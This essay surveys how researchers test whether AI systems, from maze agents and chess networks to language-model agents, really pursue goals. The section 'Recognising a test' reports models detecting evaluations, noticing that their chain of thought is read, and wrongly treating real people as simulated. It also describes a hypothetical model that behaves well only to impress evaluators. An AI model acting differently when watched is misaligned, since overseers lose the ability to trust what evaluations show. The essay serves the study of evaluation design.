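In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block argued that intelligent behaviour is not enough for intelligence. His example was an imaginary machine that stored a sensible reply for every possible conversation of a limited length.

The argument is valid, but how much it matters depends on the size of the table. For a mouse in a grid of 10 by 10 squares, each either open or a wall, a complete table needs about 3 × 10³³ entries, one for every combination of layout, mouse position and cheese position. Someone who wrote a trillion entries a second would need about 100 trillion years. If the tester picks mazes at random after the system is complete, no real computer could pass by storing all the answers, so a system that passes would have to work them out from something far shorter than the table.

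Something short need not be a goal, however. Random levels rule out memorisation but not simple rules such as "keep moving right" in CoinRun.

It also matters where the table came from. If it has the right move for 20 randomly chosen states, with four possible moves in each, luck is not a plausible explanation, because random entries would all be right only about once in a trillion attempts. Some process that was sensitive to the consequences of moves must have produced them, such as training or a programmer running a search. The table is then a record of that earlier work, and Kenton and colleagues would treat it like the thermostat.

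A behaviourist can accept all this and still say that a complete table has a goal, while someone who holds the cognitive view will say that only its maker had one. Both expect the table to behave the same way, so much of their dispute is about the word "goal". One practical difference between a planner and a table is that the planner's goal can be easier to change. An engineer might redirect a planning mouse to the lower left corner by changing a single setting, but would have to rewrite most of the table's entries to get the same result.

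### Adapting to changes requires a causal model

If a system is too small to store every answer, it must contain something else that produces them. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent which does well under a wide enough range of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. A causal model specifies which variables influence which others, and how strongly, so one can use it to work out what would happen if somebody intervened. The theorem rests on four main assumptions:

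- The agent makes one decision, and the observer knows its utility function.
- The decision does not affect the parts of the environment that determine the utility. Predictions and diagnoses usually meet this condition, but moves in a maze do not.
- No single way of deciding is best in every environment.
- The agent knows what has changed and still has low regret, meaning that it does almost as well as possible. This has to hold when someone fixes, shifts or adds noise to any of the variables, or picks between such changes at random.

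The proof works by finding the point at which a change makes the agent switch decisions. Suppose an AI has to predict whether a greenhouse plant will flower, and scores a point when it is right. The tester puts some plants under a lamp and cuts the buds off the rest. The tester tells the AI the proportions but not which treatment a particular plant received, so the AI should predict a flower as long as more than half of all the plants will flower. If it switches to predicting no flower once 37.5 percent of the plants have lost their buds, the plants that flower among the other 62.5 percent must make up half of all the plants. A plant under the lamp therefore flowers with probability 0.5/0.625, or 0.8.

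The tester then repeats the experiment with the lamps off. If the AI now switches when one plant in six has lost its buds, the probability without the lamp is 0.5/(5/6), or 0.6. The two switching points show how much difference the lamp makes, although the tester never asked about it. The AI couldn't reliably have learned this from watching an ordinary greenhouse, because growers might put their healthiest plants under the lamps.

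With enough questions of this kind, an observer can recover the causal model for everything that influences the utility, except in rare, finely balanced environments. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to the agent's regret, and weak causal links may be missing.

This is quite close to a persistence test, because the goal stays fixed while the environment changes. It also helps explain why the observer in Bellot and colleagues' medical example could predict so little after watching the AI in only one setting. But the theorem doesn't cover games or mazes, where actions affect what happens next, though Richens and Everitt expect that it could. It also assumes success under changes to every relevant variable, far more than a tester would normally try. An agent that copes with only a few changes may know only a few of the causal relations.

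The theorem assumes that the agent knows what has changed, but it also applies to an agent that adapts without this information, because that agent could adapt with the information by ignoring it. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes one way to plan when the change is unknown, which is to track the probability of each state and each possible change.

### Reaching many goals requires a world model

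*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. It defines a world model as an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. It assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other, and that these probabilities never change. The agent receives a goal as input and follows a deterministic policy. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between sequences.

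Let *n* be the largest number of subgoals in a sequence. Let δ be the largest proportion by which the agent's chance of success falls short of the best possible chance. If *P* is the true probability of a transition, an observer who sees only the agent's choices can calculate an estimate *P̂* with an error of at most:

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For example, if *P* is 0.8, δ is 0.1 and *n* is 101, the estimate is within 0.06 of the truth.

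An example shows how the proof works. Each time a robot pushes a sticky door, the door opens with probability 0.7. The observer gives the robot a goal that it can reach in two ways. It can raise its left arm and then succeed if at most *r* of its next ten pushes open the door, or raise its right arm and then succeed if more than *r* do. Raising the right arm gives the better chance of success when *r* is 6 (0.65), and raising the left arm does when *r* is 7 (0.62). A robot that switches arms at this point must be using a probability between about 0.65 and 0.74 that a push opens the door, and more pushes would narrow the range. The observer can infer this range from the robot's choices of arm, without watching it push the door.

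An agent that pursues only immediate results doesn't need a world model. To open a door, for example, it only has to represent that pushing is more likely to work than pulling, not how likely either is. Richens and colleagues prove that we can't infer anything useful about these probabilities even from an optimal agent of this kind.

Experiments also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered models were still accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle longer sequences.

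Richens and colleagues stress that the theorem shows that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. A table listing the right first action for every goal would also contain a world model in this sense. So the theorem establishes what information a competent system must hold, but not what form that information takes.

The theorem also doesn't apply directly to the mouse, which has no way to receive a different goal. Handling new goals requires less knowledge than handling a changed environment. If a lamp and a heater always come on together, an agent can learn to reach many goals without knowing whether one switches on the other. If somebody disconnected the lamp, the agent would need to know this.

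### Extensions from 2026

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and to environments that agents can't fully see. For agents that choose partly at random, δ must be below one half, because otherwise an agent could toss a coin between the two options every time and we could learn nothing from its choices.

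Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for deterministic agents. Suppose the observer asks the robot to choose between several successful pushes in a row and a failure on a single push. If each push succeeds with probability 0.7, three successes in a row have a 0.343 chance, more than the 0.3 chance of a failure, but four have only a 0.24 chance. The robot's choices in these two cases show that the probability of a successful push is between about 0.68 and 0.72.

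Cifuentes points out that the result for environments the agent can't see holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. After its first choice, the agent can move at random and still do as well as possible, because it has unlimited time and the goals refer to the real states, whether or not the agent can tell that it has reached them. So it only needs to know which of two events is more probable. That knowledge is a world model in the theorem's sense, but it is much less than most people mean by the term.

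In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) question whether any real agent is as general as the 2025 theorem requires. They consider agents whose actions are fully determined by the current state and the goal. If such an agent is not optimal, then for any δ below 1 there is a goal long enough that the agent misses the bound, because small errors add up over many steps, as they do for a chess player who puts off a checkmate.

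Lu and colleagues therefore check one transition at a time, using goals whose success depends only on that transition. An agent might have an accurate model of logging in to a website and a poor one of the pages it never visits, so success in one part of a persistence test's environment supports a claim only about the system's model of that part. Their error bound is also tighter, at about 0.04 compared with 0.17 from the formula above when *P* is 0.5, *n* is 20 and δ is 0.05. But the tester has to know the transition's true probability, because the procedure checks the agent's choices against it.

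### Look-ahead in a chess network

None of these theorems shows that a system plans, so researchers have also looked inside trained networks. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network that proposes moves in Leela Chess Zero, called the policy network, without the search that normally accompanies it. They used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved but a weaker one did not.

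The network keeps a separate set of numbers for each square of the board. Jenner and colleagues replaced the numbers for one square with those from a slightly altered position, then measured how far the network's preference for the right move fell. It fell unusually far when they chose the square where the player would land on its following turn. Replacing that square's numbers in one of the later layers had the same average effect as lowering the right move's probability from 50 to 13 percent. The researchers also found a single number, out of about 1.5 million of its kind, that carries information from that square back to the square of the immediate move. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting it to zero had an effect at least as large as a drop from 50 to 18 percent. A simple classifier could predict the player's move on the following turn from the network's activity with 92 percent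 accuracy.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that a chess network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and about more than one line of play, though this depends heavily on the position.

People disagree about whether this amounts to search. A critic argued that the network may have learned to recognise patterns that span several moves, and tested it on 1,895 composed chess problems with only one winning move. The network chose the right first move slightly more than half the time. A program that searched for checkmate should find shorter checkmates more easily, but the network did better on longer ones. It also estimated its chance of winning at about 40 percent in the checkmate problems it solved and 30 percent in those it didn't, so it was only slightly more confident when it found the winning move. One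 of the original researchers replied that these problems might be so hard that the network often found the first move by luck, and agreed that look-ahead may explain only a small part of the network's strength.

The evidence that future moves influence the network's choice seems strong for the selected puzzles. The evidence that the network generally searches through alternatives is much weaker, particularly in composed problems, the kind of unfamiliar position a persistence test would use. Results from interfering with a network's activity can also be misleading. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* reports that such interference changed another chess network's evaluations, but control experiments cast doubt on the obvious explanation.

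Even when the network really looks ahead, it may not play the move it finds. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that Leela's network would choose at each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the network would have chosen the winning move at a middle layer but chose a different move in its final output. Most of these puzzles required a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. The look-ahead mechanism was working normally, and in 97 percent of cases the network's evaluation favoured the position after the winning move. When the researchers weakened the network's preference for safe play, it solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles.

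The network had found the winning move, but a habit that works well in most positions overrode it. A tester who saw only the moves might instead conclude that the network couldn't find the win or wasn't trying to win.

### Plans for pushing boxes

Evidence of planning is clearer in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of how the boxes move. They count a system as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by their predicted consequences and acts on the result.

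Bush and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict, from the network's activity, the direction from which the player would next step onto each square of the board and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Drawn as arrows on the board, these predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. In one level, the network started on a short route that was blocked and replaced it with a longer one. By altering these internal plans, the researchers could steer what the player did.

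Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of the mechanism in a similar network. Some of its connections encode how each action changes a position, which is part of a world model. These connections extend a path one square at a time. When the path runs into an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, so another path can take over.

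This network meets many of the cognitive view's requirements. But its targets are always visible on the board and its task never changes, so the experiments don't show whether it stores the goal of filling targets separately from its skill at pushing boxes.

### One model, several goals

Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, show how little a world model can reveal about a goal. They studied agents that estimate the value of each action for each goal they trained on. Their method keeps these values fixed and adjusts a candidate world model until it agrees with them:

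*Q*(*s*, *a*, *g*) = Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) [ *r*(*s*′, *g*) + γ*V*(*s*′, *g*) ]

*Q* is the agent's value for taking action *a* in state *s* when its goal is *g*. *P* is the candidate model's probability of reaching state *s*′, *r* is the reward there, *V* is the value of continuing from there, and γ makes later rewards count for less. The sum covers every possible next state.

A single goal may not be enough to identify the model. In a maze with one exit, the values show whether a step brings the agent closer to the exit, but not which of two equally distant squares the step leads to. A second exit, closer to one of those squares than the other, would distinguish them.

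Letcher and colleagues trained agents to drive an underpowered car in a valley, some with goals about its position and others with goals about its speed. The world models the researchers recovered from the two groups were almost identical. In another experiment, they used the model from an agent that had learned only to move a robot arm to certain positions to train policies that reached chosen speeds almost as well as possible. An accurate world model is therefore compatible with very different goals.

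None of the theorems here shows that an agent which keeps succeeding must store one goal, either. Richens and colleagues calculate a world model from an agent's choices and its known goal. To work out the goal from the choices, an observer must know the world model instead, and even then generally has to see optimal behaviour in several environments to identify the goal fully.

A neural network trained to move a mouse through a maze to cheese may not store a single destination. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network (2023)* examines a network trained with the cheese always somewhere in the 5-by-5 area at the upper right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the upper-right corner, depending on the maze. The researchers found several parts of the network that track where the cheese is, and they could partly control where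 the mouse went by changing the activity in those parts. These results fit two competing tendencies, one to go to the cheese and one to go to the corner, better than a single destination.

A tester who happened to use only mazes in which the mouse went to the corner would have concluded that it had one goal, and would have predicted its route correctly every time. If a system passes in many randomly chosen states, we can reasonably infer that it has information about what its actions lead to in states of that kind. To show that it also stores a single goal, researchers would need to find something inside it that they could change to make it pursue a new target just as skilfully in every maze.

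## Which system and which goal are tested in a language model

In the maze experiments, the tester is clearly studying the trained network that moves the mouse. With a language model, it is less clear which system is being tested. The core of the model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Other software uses these probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The result may be one side of a chat, a list of chess moves or a command to another program. If the text seems to serve a goal, that goal could belong to several things.

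### Four candidates for the agent

The table gives a candidate goal for each. In the first three rows, the network continues written records of chess games.

| What might be the agent | A candidate goal | A change the tester could make | What the goal predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training process | Reduce errors in predicting the training text | Use games in which both players try to lose | It produces a network that predicts losing moves |
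| The network as a predictor of text | Give accurate probabilities for what comes next | Open the game with random moves | It predicts the moves of someone who would open like that |
| The character the text portrays | Win the game | Open the game with random moves | The character plays the best moves it can find |
| The model with tools and a task | Complete the task | Disable one of the tools | It looks for another way |

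The training process adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until its predictions improve. It would fit the network to different text just as easily, so Kenton and colleagues would count it as an agent. But it works much like Flint's square-root program, which moves an estimate down a slope, and few people would call that program an agent. Training also usually ends before the public uses the model, so even if the training process passes the test, we can infer little about what the finished model will do.

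The predictor's goal can be defined narrowly or broadly. In *Simulators*, Janus describes a narrow one, the "simulation objective", which is to start from how common each kind of text was in training, update on the text so far, and output the resulting probabilities. A broader goal would be to predict as well as possible by any available means. Astral Codex Ten points out that a person asked to predict a manuscript's text might phone a librarian at Oxford to ask what it contains, while GPT, OpenAI's text predictor, doesn't consider such options.

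However, a bare network can't phone anyone, so not doing so is weak evidence about its goal. A fairer test would use something it can do. The tokens it produces become part of the text it has to predict next, so a network with the broader goal could steer towards text that is easy to predict, such as endless repetition. A network with only the simulation objective would produce such text no more often than it appeared in similar training data.

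A character's goal comes from the text that introduces the character. The same language model can continue a story about a ruthless chess champion or one about a bored beginner, so testers have to say which character they are testing.

The last candidate is a language-model agent, a language model run in a loop with a task, tools and a record of what it has done. Its goal usually comes from the user. For example, two copies of one network could negotiate the price of a car, one trying to get the highest price and the other the lowest. Each might pass a persistence test for its own goal, but no single goal about the price would predict what both copies do.

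### A chess player that matches its opponents' standard

Small chess-playing language models show how much it matters which system and goal are tested. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two networks on 16 million human games from Lichess. The training text contained only the written moves, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and the networks learned to predict the next character. Karvonen did not give them the rules or reward them for winning.

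Both networks still made legal moves more than 99 percent of the time. The larger one scored 64 percent, with a draw counting as half a win, against the weakest setting of Stockfish, which is rated about 1300. Karvonen checked a random sample of 100 games against the full training set and found that each differed from every game in it by the tenth turn, so the network wasn't replaying memorised games.

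Using the larger network's internal activity, simple classifiers identified what was on each square of the board with 99.6 percent accuracy. They also distinguished players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5 percent accuracy, compared with 69.3 percent for a network with random weights. Both kinds of information are useful for predicting the next move, which depends on the position and the player's skill.

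The network also uses its information about the board. When Karvonen erased a piece from the internal board without changing the written moves, the share of the larger network's moves that were legal on a board without that piece rose from 40.5 to 92 percent.

Karvonen computed a direction for skill by averaging the network's activity over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracting the average for 2,000 games by weak ones. Adding this direction to the network's activity should make it predict stronger play, and subtracting it should lead to weaker play. The networks played Stockfish from the normal starting position and from positions reached by 20 random moves, with 5,000 games for each result.

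| Network and opening | Unchanged | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| Larger, random | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| Smaller, normal | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| Smaller, random | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

Random openings lowered the larger network's performance by 53 percentage points. Adding the skill direction restored half of that loss, so the network evidently still had some of the missing strength but wasn't using it.

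Karvonen's explanation is that the network treats a game with random moves as one between weak players and so predicts more weak moves. The skill classifier's results support this, since it labelled 99.4 percent of 4,000 games with random openings as low-skill. An accurate predictor would also infer from blunders that the players are weak. If weak and strong players are equally common, and a weak player is 100 times as likely as a strong one to make a particular string of blunders, then a player who makes them has a 100/101 chance of being weak, or about 99 percent.

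But the classifier had only two labels, and a game of random moves fits neither very well. The experiment with the skill direction is better evidence. If that direction simply improved the network's chess, it should also have helped in normal games, but it added less than 3 points to the larger network's score in those games. Karvonen suggests that normal games left little room for improvement, because the players in the training games had an average rating of 1690. *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, Karvonen's earlier account of the work, gives the best network a rating of about 1500.

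Unbalanced positions don't explain the fall either. Random moves may give one side a large advantage, but if they favour each side equally often, the results should move towards 50 percent, and both networks fell far below that.

Lost ability may partly explain why the skill direction did not restore all of the model's strength. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, by Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, studied the largest chess network from Ruoss and colleagues, which learned from Stockfish's ratings of moves. The network plays at a rating of about 2750 in ordinary chess but falls closer to amateur level in Chess960, a version that shuffles the pieces on the back row. Its training did not reward imitating weak players, so the fall looks like a loss of skill in unfamiliar positions. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) also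 cites evidence that models trained on sequences fail to learn the exact rules that produced those sequences.

Karvonen's network fails the persistence test if the candidate goal is to win, because it plays weak moves after a bad opening, when a player trying to win would use all its skill, whoever caused the bad opening. But if the candidate goal is to predict the next character, a tester should expect those weak moves, and the network passes. A tester who knew only its normal games would have had little reason to prefer one goal to the other.

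It is less certain that the network passes the test for the goal of prediction than that it fails the test for the goal of winning. Nobody continued these random games, so there are no actual next moves to compare with the network's predictions. The results could also be explained by a fixed rule, "play as well as the moves so far". Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by giving a larger model, one that reads ordinary language, a text saying that a grandmaster is taking over from a beginner. An accurate predictor should then expect better moves, while a model following the fixed rule would continue the bad play.

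### Role play, interpretation and scepticism

Some writers think this distinction between the network and its players applies to language models generally. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) use "simulator" for the network combined with the software that picks tokens, and "simulacra" for the characters it produces. In their view, a character can appear to have beliefs and goals, but the simulator has no beliefs, goals or agency of its own. Janus compares the simulator to the laws of physics, which govern rocks as well as people with all sorts of values.

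Shanahan and colleagues also doubt that a chatbot settles on one character. They describe a game of 20 questions in which the chatbot claims to have thought of an object. If the user asks what the object was and then regenerates the answer, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. A person who had chosen an object would name the same one each time. They say the chatbot similarly has a range of possible characters, which narrows as the conversation continues.

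This suggests testing a character by changing the kind of story it is in, rather than the obstacles in its path. Suppose a chatbot plays a car dealer who wants to sell a car, and the user gradually turns the conversation into a romance. The chatbot should try less to sell the car as the romance takes over if the goal depends on the role, and keep returning to the sale if it doesn't. The tester should also generate many continuations from the same point, because different goals may predict different continuations.

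Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge that when a chatbot can send email or use the web, the difference between playing an agent and being one "starts to look a little moot". For example, a chatbot that is only playing a thief can still take a user's money.

Other philosophers are willing to ascribe beliefs and desires to the model itself. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) argue that the view that language models only pass on what people have written, as a library does, has trouble explaining how models can use new names to refer to new things. One solution is interpretationism, on which a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald emphasise that very simple creatures could meet this standard, and that meeting it doesn't show whether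 a system is conscious.

Interpretationism, which is close to Dennett's view, gets from the persistence test a stricter standard for when a goal explains behavior well. "It wants to win" explains the behavior of Karvonen's network well in normal games but badly after random openings. An interpretationist who considers both should therefore hesitate to say that the network wants to win.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein divide the title question into whether language models have internal representations and whether they have dispositions to act. They argue that the models meet key conditions of several theories of representation. The persistence test is mainly relevant to whether the models have dispositions to act.

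Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have the right kind. Even if that is correct, a model without those intentions could still pass a persistence test for winning at chess, much as a mouse can pursue cheese without meaning anything by it.

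Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025), gives a broader reason for doubt, which is that people are quick to see agency in anything that moves or talks in the right way, even in geometric shapes on a screen. Wong therefore wants evidence about a system's internal organisation as well as its behaviour, and thinks we would withdraw a judgement of agency if we found nothing inside to support it. Wong's doubt about ChatGPT also rested partly on its poor scores in tests of abstract reasoning. Better models can remove that reason, but better behaviour alone would not provide the internal evidence Wong wants.

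Someone who thinks a chatbot plays a character with a goal and someone who thinks the chatbot itself has the goal may expect the same behaviour while the role lasts. They disagree about what happens when the role changes, which a tester can check. Their remaining disagreement is the one between the behaviourist and cognitive views.

### What reinforcement learning changes

Shanahan and colleagues limited their discussion to base models, which have learned only to predict text. Developers usually train chatbots further with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people or other programs rate highly, or that solve a problem. After this training, the network's probabilities are no longer just estimates of what comes next in ordinary text.

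Suppose 60 percent of the web pages that answer a certain question get it wrong. An accurate predictor of web pages would give a wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If training rewards only correct answers, the model should learn to give the right answer almost every time. "Predict web text" would then be a poor candidate for the model's goal, and "answer correctly" a better one, although "get a high rating" might lead to the same answers.

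Wong thinks reinforcement learning counts in favour of agency because it makes a system's outputs depend on how well they achieve a reward, which gives some reason to say that the system has its own goals. But the same kind of training could produce a lookup table for tic-tac-toe, so the tester still has to see what the system does in new states.

Karvonen's network would make a good test case. Someone could reward it for winning games from the normal starting position, then test it again on random openings. If it played near its full strength, "win" would have become a better description of its goal. If it still played weakly until someone added the skill direction, the reward would have improved its chess without changing its tendency to match the level of play earlier in the game.

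Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a network learns to simulate many characters from its original training text, and that later training mostly selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, people who use a chatbot interact with something like a character in a story, and the Assistant is the natural candidate for the agent.

*The persona selection model* also describes a range of views about what lies behind the Assistant. At one extreme, an outer agent uses the Assistant as a puppet for its own ends. At the other, the network is like a neutral operating system that runs the Assistant. Anthropic's summary of the paper leaves open whether later training also adds agency separate from any character and goals beyond producing plausible text. A commenter on *The persona selection model* points to the forecast *AI 2027*, in which large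 amounts of reinforcement learning distort the existing character.

A tester could look for an outer agent by having one trained network play several characters in the same unfamiliar state. If the network is neutral, each character should pursue its own goal, even if that goal is to lose at chess. If all the characters also pursued some other aim, such as getting a high score from whoever was grading the game, that aim would more likely belong to the network than to the characters. It could also come from the Assistant, since later training may make it hard for the network to stop playing that character.

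Anthropic's *The Assistant Axis* reports that, in the network activity of three models, the direction accounting for most of the variation between characters runs from Assistant-like roles, such as consultant and analyst, to roles such as ghost and hermit. If a chatbot stopped pursuing its goal in a strange situation, researchers could check whether its activity had also moved away from the Assistant end. That would suggest that the character had changed, just as Karvonen's classifier suggested that the network had switched to predicting a weak player. However, the direction only measures how much a character resembles the Assistant, so it can't show what the character wants.

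### Unknown training data

Karvonen could check whether a game was new because the training set was available and contained only chess. Companies rarely disclose the text they train their large models on, and there is too much of it for anyone to know well. For example, people have long written about tic-tac-toe in which three in a row loses, so the rule change that defeats the table program may be familiar to a chatbot.

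The categories from Witty and colleagues don't help much either. Researchers could create states in Amidar that no player would ever reach, but almost any situation a tester can describe to a language model in words is one that somebody else could already have described.

Testers can easily produce text that is new word for word, since even Karvonen's small network was playing unique games by the tenth turn, but they can't easily establish that a model faces a new kind of situation. A puzzle with new names and numbers may require a method that appears in thousands of textbooks, and a model that has learned the method could solve it without pursuing anything beyond the next step.

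Events after training can provide new test material, but a wrong answer about them may only show that the model lacks information. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a chatbot whose training ended before Argentina won the men's football World Cup in 2022, and which has no access to the web or today's date. It says that France are the champions. A tester who proposed the goal "give true answers" might record a failure, although a truthful person with the same information would say the same thing.

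A situation where rival explanations predict different behaviour is therefore more useful than one that is merely new. Even a fairly familiar situation can be informative if a memorised answer would work against the candidate goal.

### Learning within a conversation

A language model's weights are usually fixed after training, but its behaviour can still change as the text grows. Given a few examples of a new task, it will often continue the pattern correctly. This makes it hard to apply Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects.

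Suppose a model controls a heater by writing "up" or "down", and someone swaps the effects of the two commands. After a few readings in which "up" cools the room, the model writes "down" instead. The thermostat in the earlier example could not do this. As with the minimax program, whether this counts as a change of policy depends on whether the new readings are part of the input.

A co-author of *Discovering Agents* suggested treating as the policy whatever stays fixed within a game and can change between games. For a language model, what counts as the policy then depends on how the tester arranges the games. If ten games take place in one conversation, the model can use what happened in earlier games to change how it plays later ones. If each game starts a new conversation, the model begins from the same place every time. The same network could look like an agent in the first arrangement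 and like the product of an agent in the second.

For the persistence test, the tester can avoid this question by stating how much text the model keeps and giving the model enough readings to detect the change. Even then, switching from "up" to "down" may not show that the model wants a warm room. In most written accounts of a faulty heater, the person eventually tries the other button, so a good predictor of text would switch buttons too.

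The two explanations predict different choices if the earlier text contains bad decisions. The tester could write a record in which the model has already chosen "up" ten times while the room got colder. A model that continues the pattern would choose "up" again, while one that wants the room warm would choose "down". Karvonen's random openings worked in much the same way, because the network was given a record of bad play and continued it. However, a model that chose "up" again might be faithfully portraying a foolish character, since a sensible one wouldn't have made the first ten choices. To check for this, the tester can repeat the test with a record that attributes those choices to somebody else.

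### Recognising a test

A language model may have read a great deal about how researchers test language models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In one of its tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 percent of runs, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report on the findings, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. In other work, AISI found that every model it tested could reliably tell the institute's scenarios from real use when asked to.

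A model can suspect that it is being tested without changing what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a separate measurement in which Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity. In 43 percent of transcripts, a judge model found signs that Mythos 5.2 was treating the situation as a test and linked them to a specific choice it made. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36 percent. But cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this changed the model's behaviour.

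The persistence test is especially vulnerable to this problem because it relies on unusual situations, which are more likely to look like tests. Suppose the candidate goal is to protect a user's files, and the tester gives the model a strange opportunity to finish its work sooner by deleting them. A model with that goal would leave the files alone. A model whose goal was to impress evaluators would also leave them alone if it suspected a trap, but it would be protecting its reputation rather than the files.

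Models can also be wrong about whether a situation is real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the real people it was targeting were part of a simulation.

The tester therefore has to treat the model's belief about being tested as part of the information it has, and check whether that belief changes its behavior. cheema uses the term "evaluation invariance" for how similarly a model behaves whether or not it thinks it is being evaluated. To measure this, the tester could prepare two versions of each situation, one with obvious signs of a test and one made to look like ordinary use, and assign them at random. If the model protected the files in 95 of 100 obvious tests but only 60 of 100 ordinary-looking cases, protecting files would be a poor description of its goal. Equal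 results would be more reassuring, provided the model had believed that the ordinary-looking cases were real.

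## Language-model agents in altered and long tasks

A user normally tells a language-model agent what to do, so a tester has an obvious candidate for the agent's goal. It is harder to tell whether the agent keeps to that goal when the situation changes or the task is long. If the agent stops making progress, it may lack a skill, have a false belief or be doing something else, and researchers have tried several ways to distinguish these explanations.

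### Using the abilities a model has

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Tom Everitt and colleagues ask how fully a model uses its abilities to reach a given goal. They first measure those abilities separately.

In one of their tasks, a model has three, four or five virtual blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, and must build the tallest tower it can from two of them. The model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error, typically about a tenth of the block's height. If two blocks are 8 and 9 cm high and the model measures each once, it will put them in the wrong order about one time in five. If it averages 16 measurements of each, it will do so about once in 2,000 attempts.

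In a separate task, the model only has to report the height of one block. The researchers record its errors, then simulate 10,000 towers by adding errors of that size to the true heights and picking the two blocks that look tallest. This predicts how well the model would do if it measured as carefully in the larger task. The score is:

GD = (*R* − *R*₀) / (*R*_c − *R*₀)

*R* is the model's average result, *R*₀ is the average result of choosing at random, and *R*_c is the result expected from the model's measured abilities. If random towers average 15 cm, the model's towers average 16 cm, and the height expected from its abilities is 17 cm, the model scores 0.5. A less capable model that also averages 16 cm scores 1 if 16 cm is the height expected from its abilities. A model can therefore get full marks without solving the task perfectly.

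The other tasks involve dividing the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In the simplest, the model knows the heights and only has to state an arrangement. In another, it also has to build the towers, while random actions replace 20 percent of its own and excerpts from Wikipedia sometimes interrupt it. The last task adds the noisy measurements.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most scored below 1, especially when they had to take measurements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and may have reached 1 within the margin of error. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them.

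The random actions and interruptions did less damage than one might expect. No model built the equal towers perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still scored very high because they built about as well in the larger task as when building was their only task. Two GPT-4 models built almost perfectly in the building-only test but no better than the others in the larger task, so they scored lower.

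Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it did much worse than its abilities predicted. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable trait.

A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model has no goal. Developers may train models to give short answers and finish promptly, and a model that balanced brevity and speed against the height of its tower would measure less. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this and compare it to people and animals saving energy. The score also depends on the model making a full effort in the separate skill tests. If it is careless there too, the prediction will be too low and the score too high.

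### Mazes that change without getting harder

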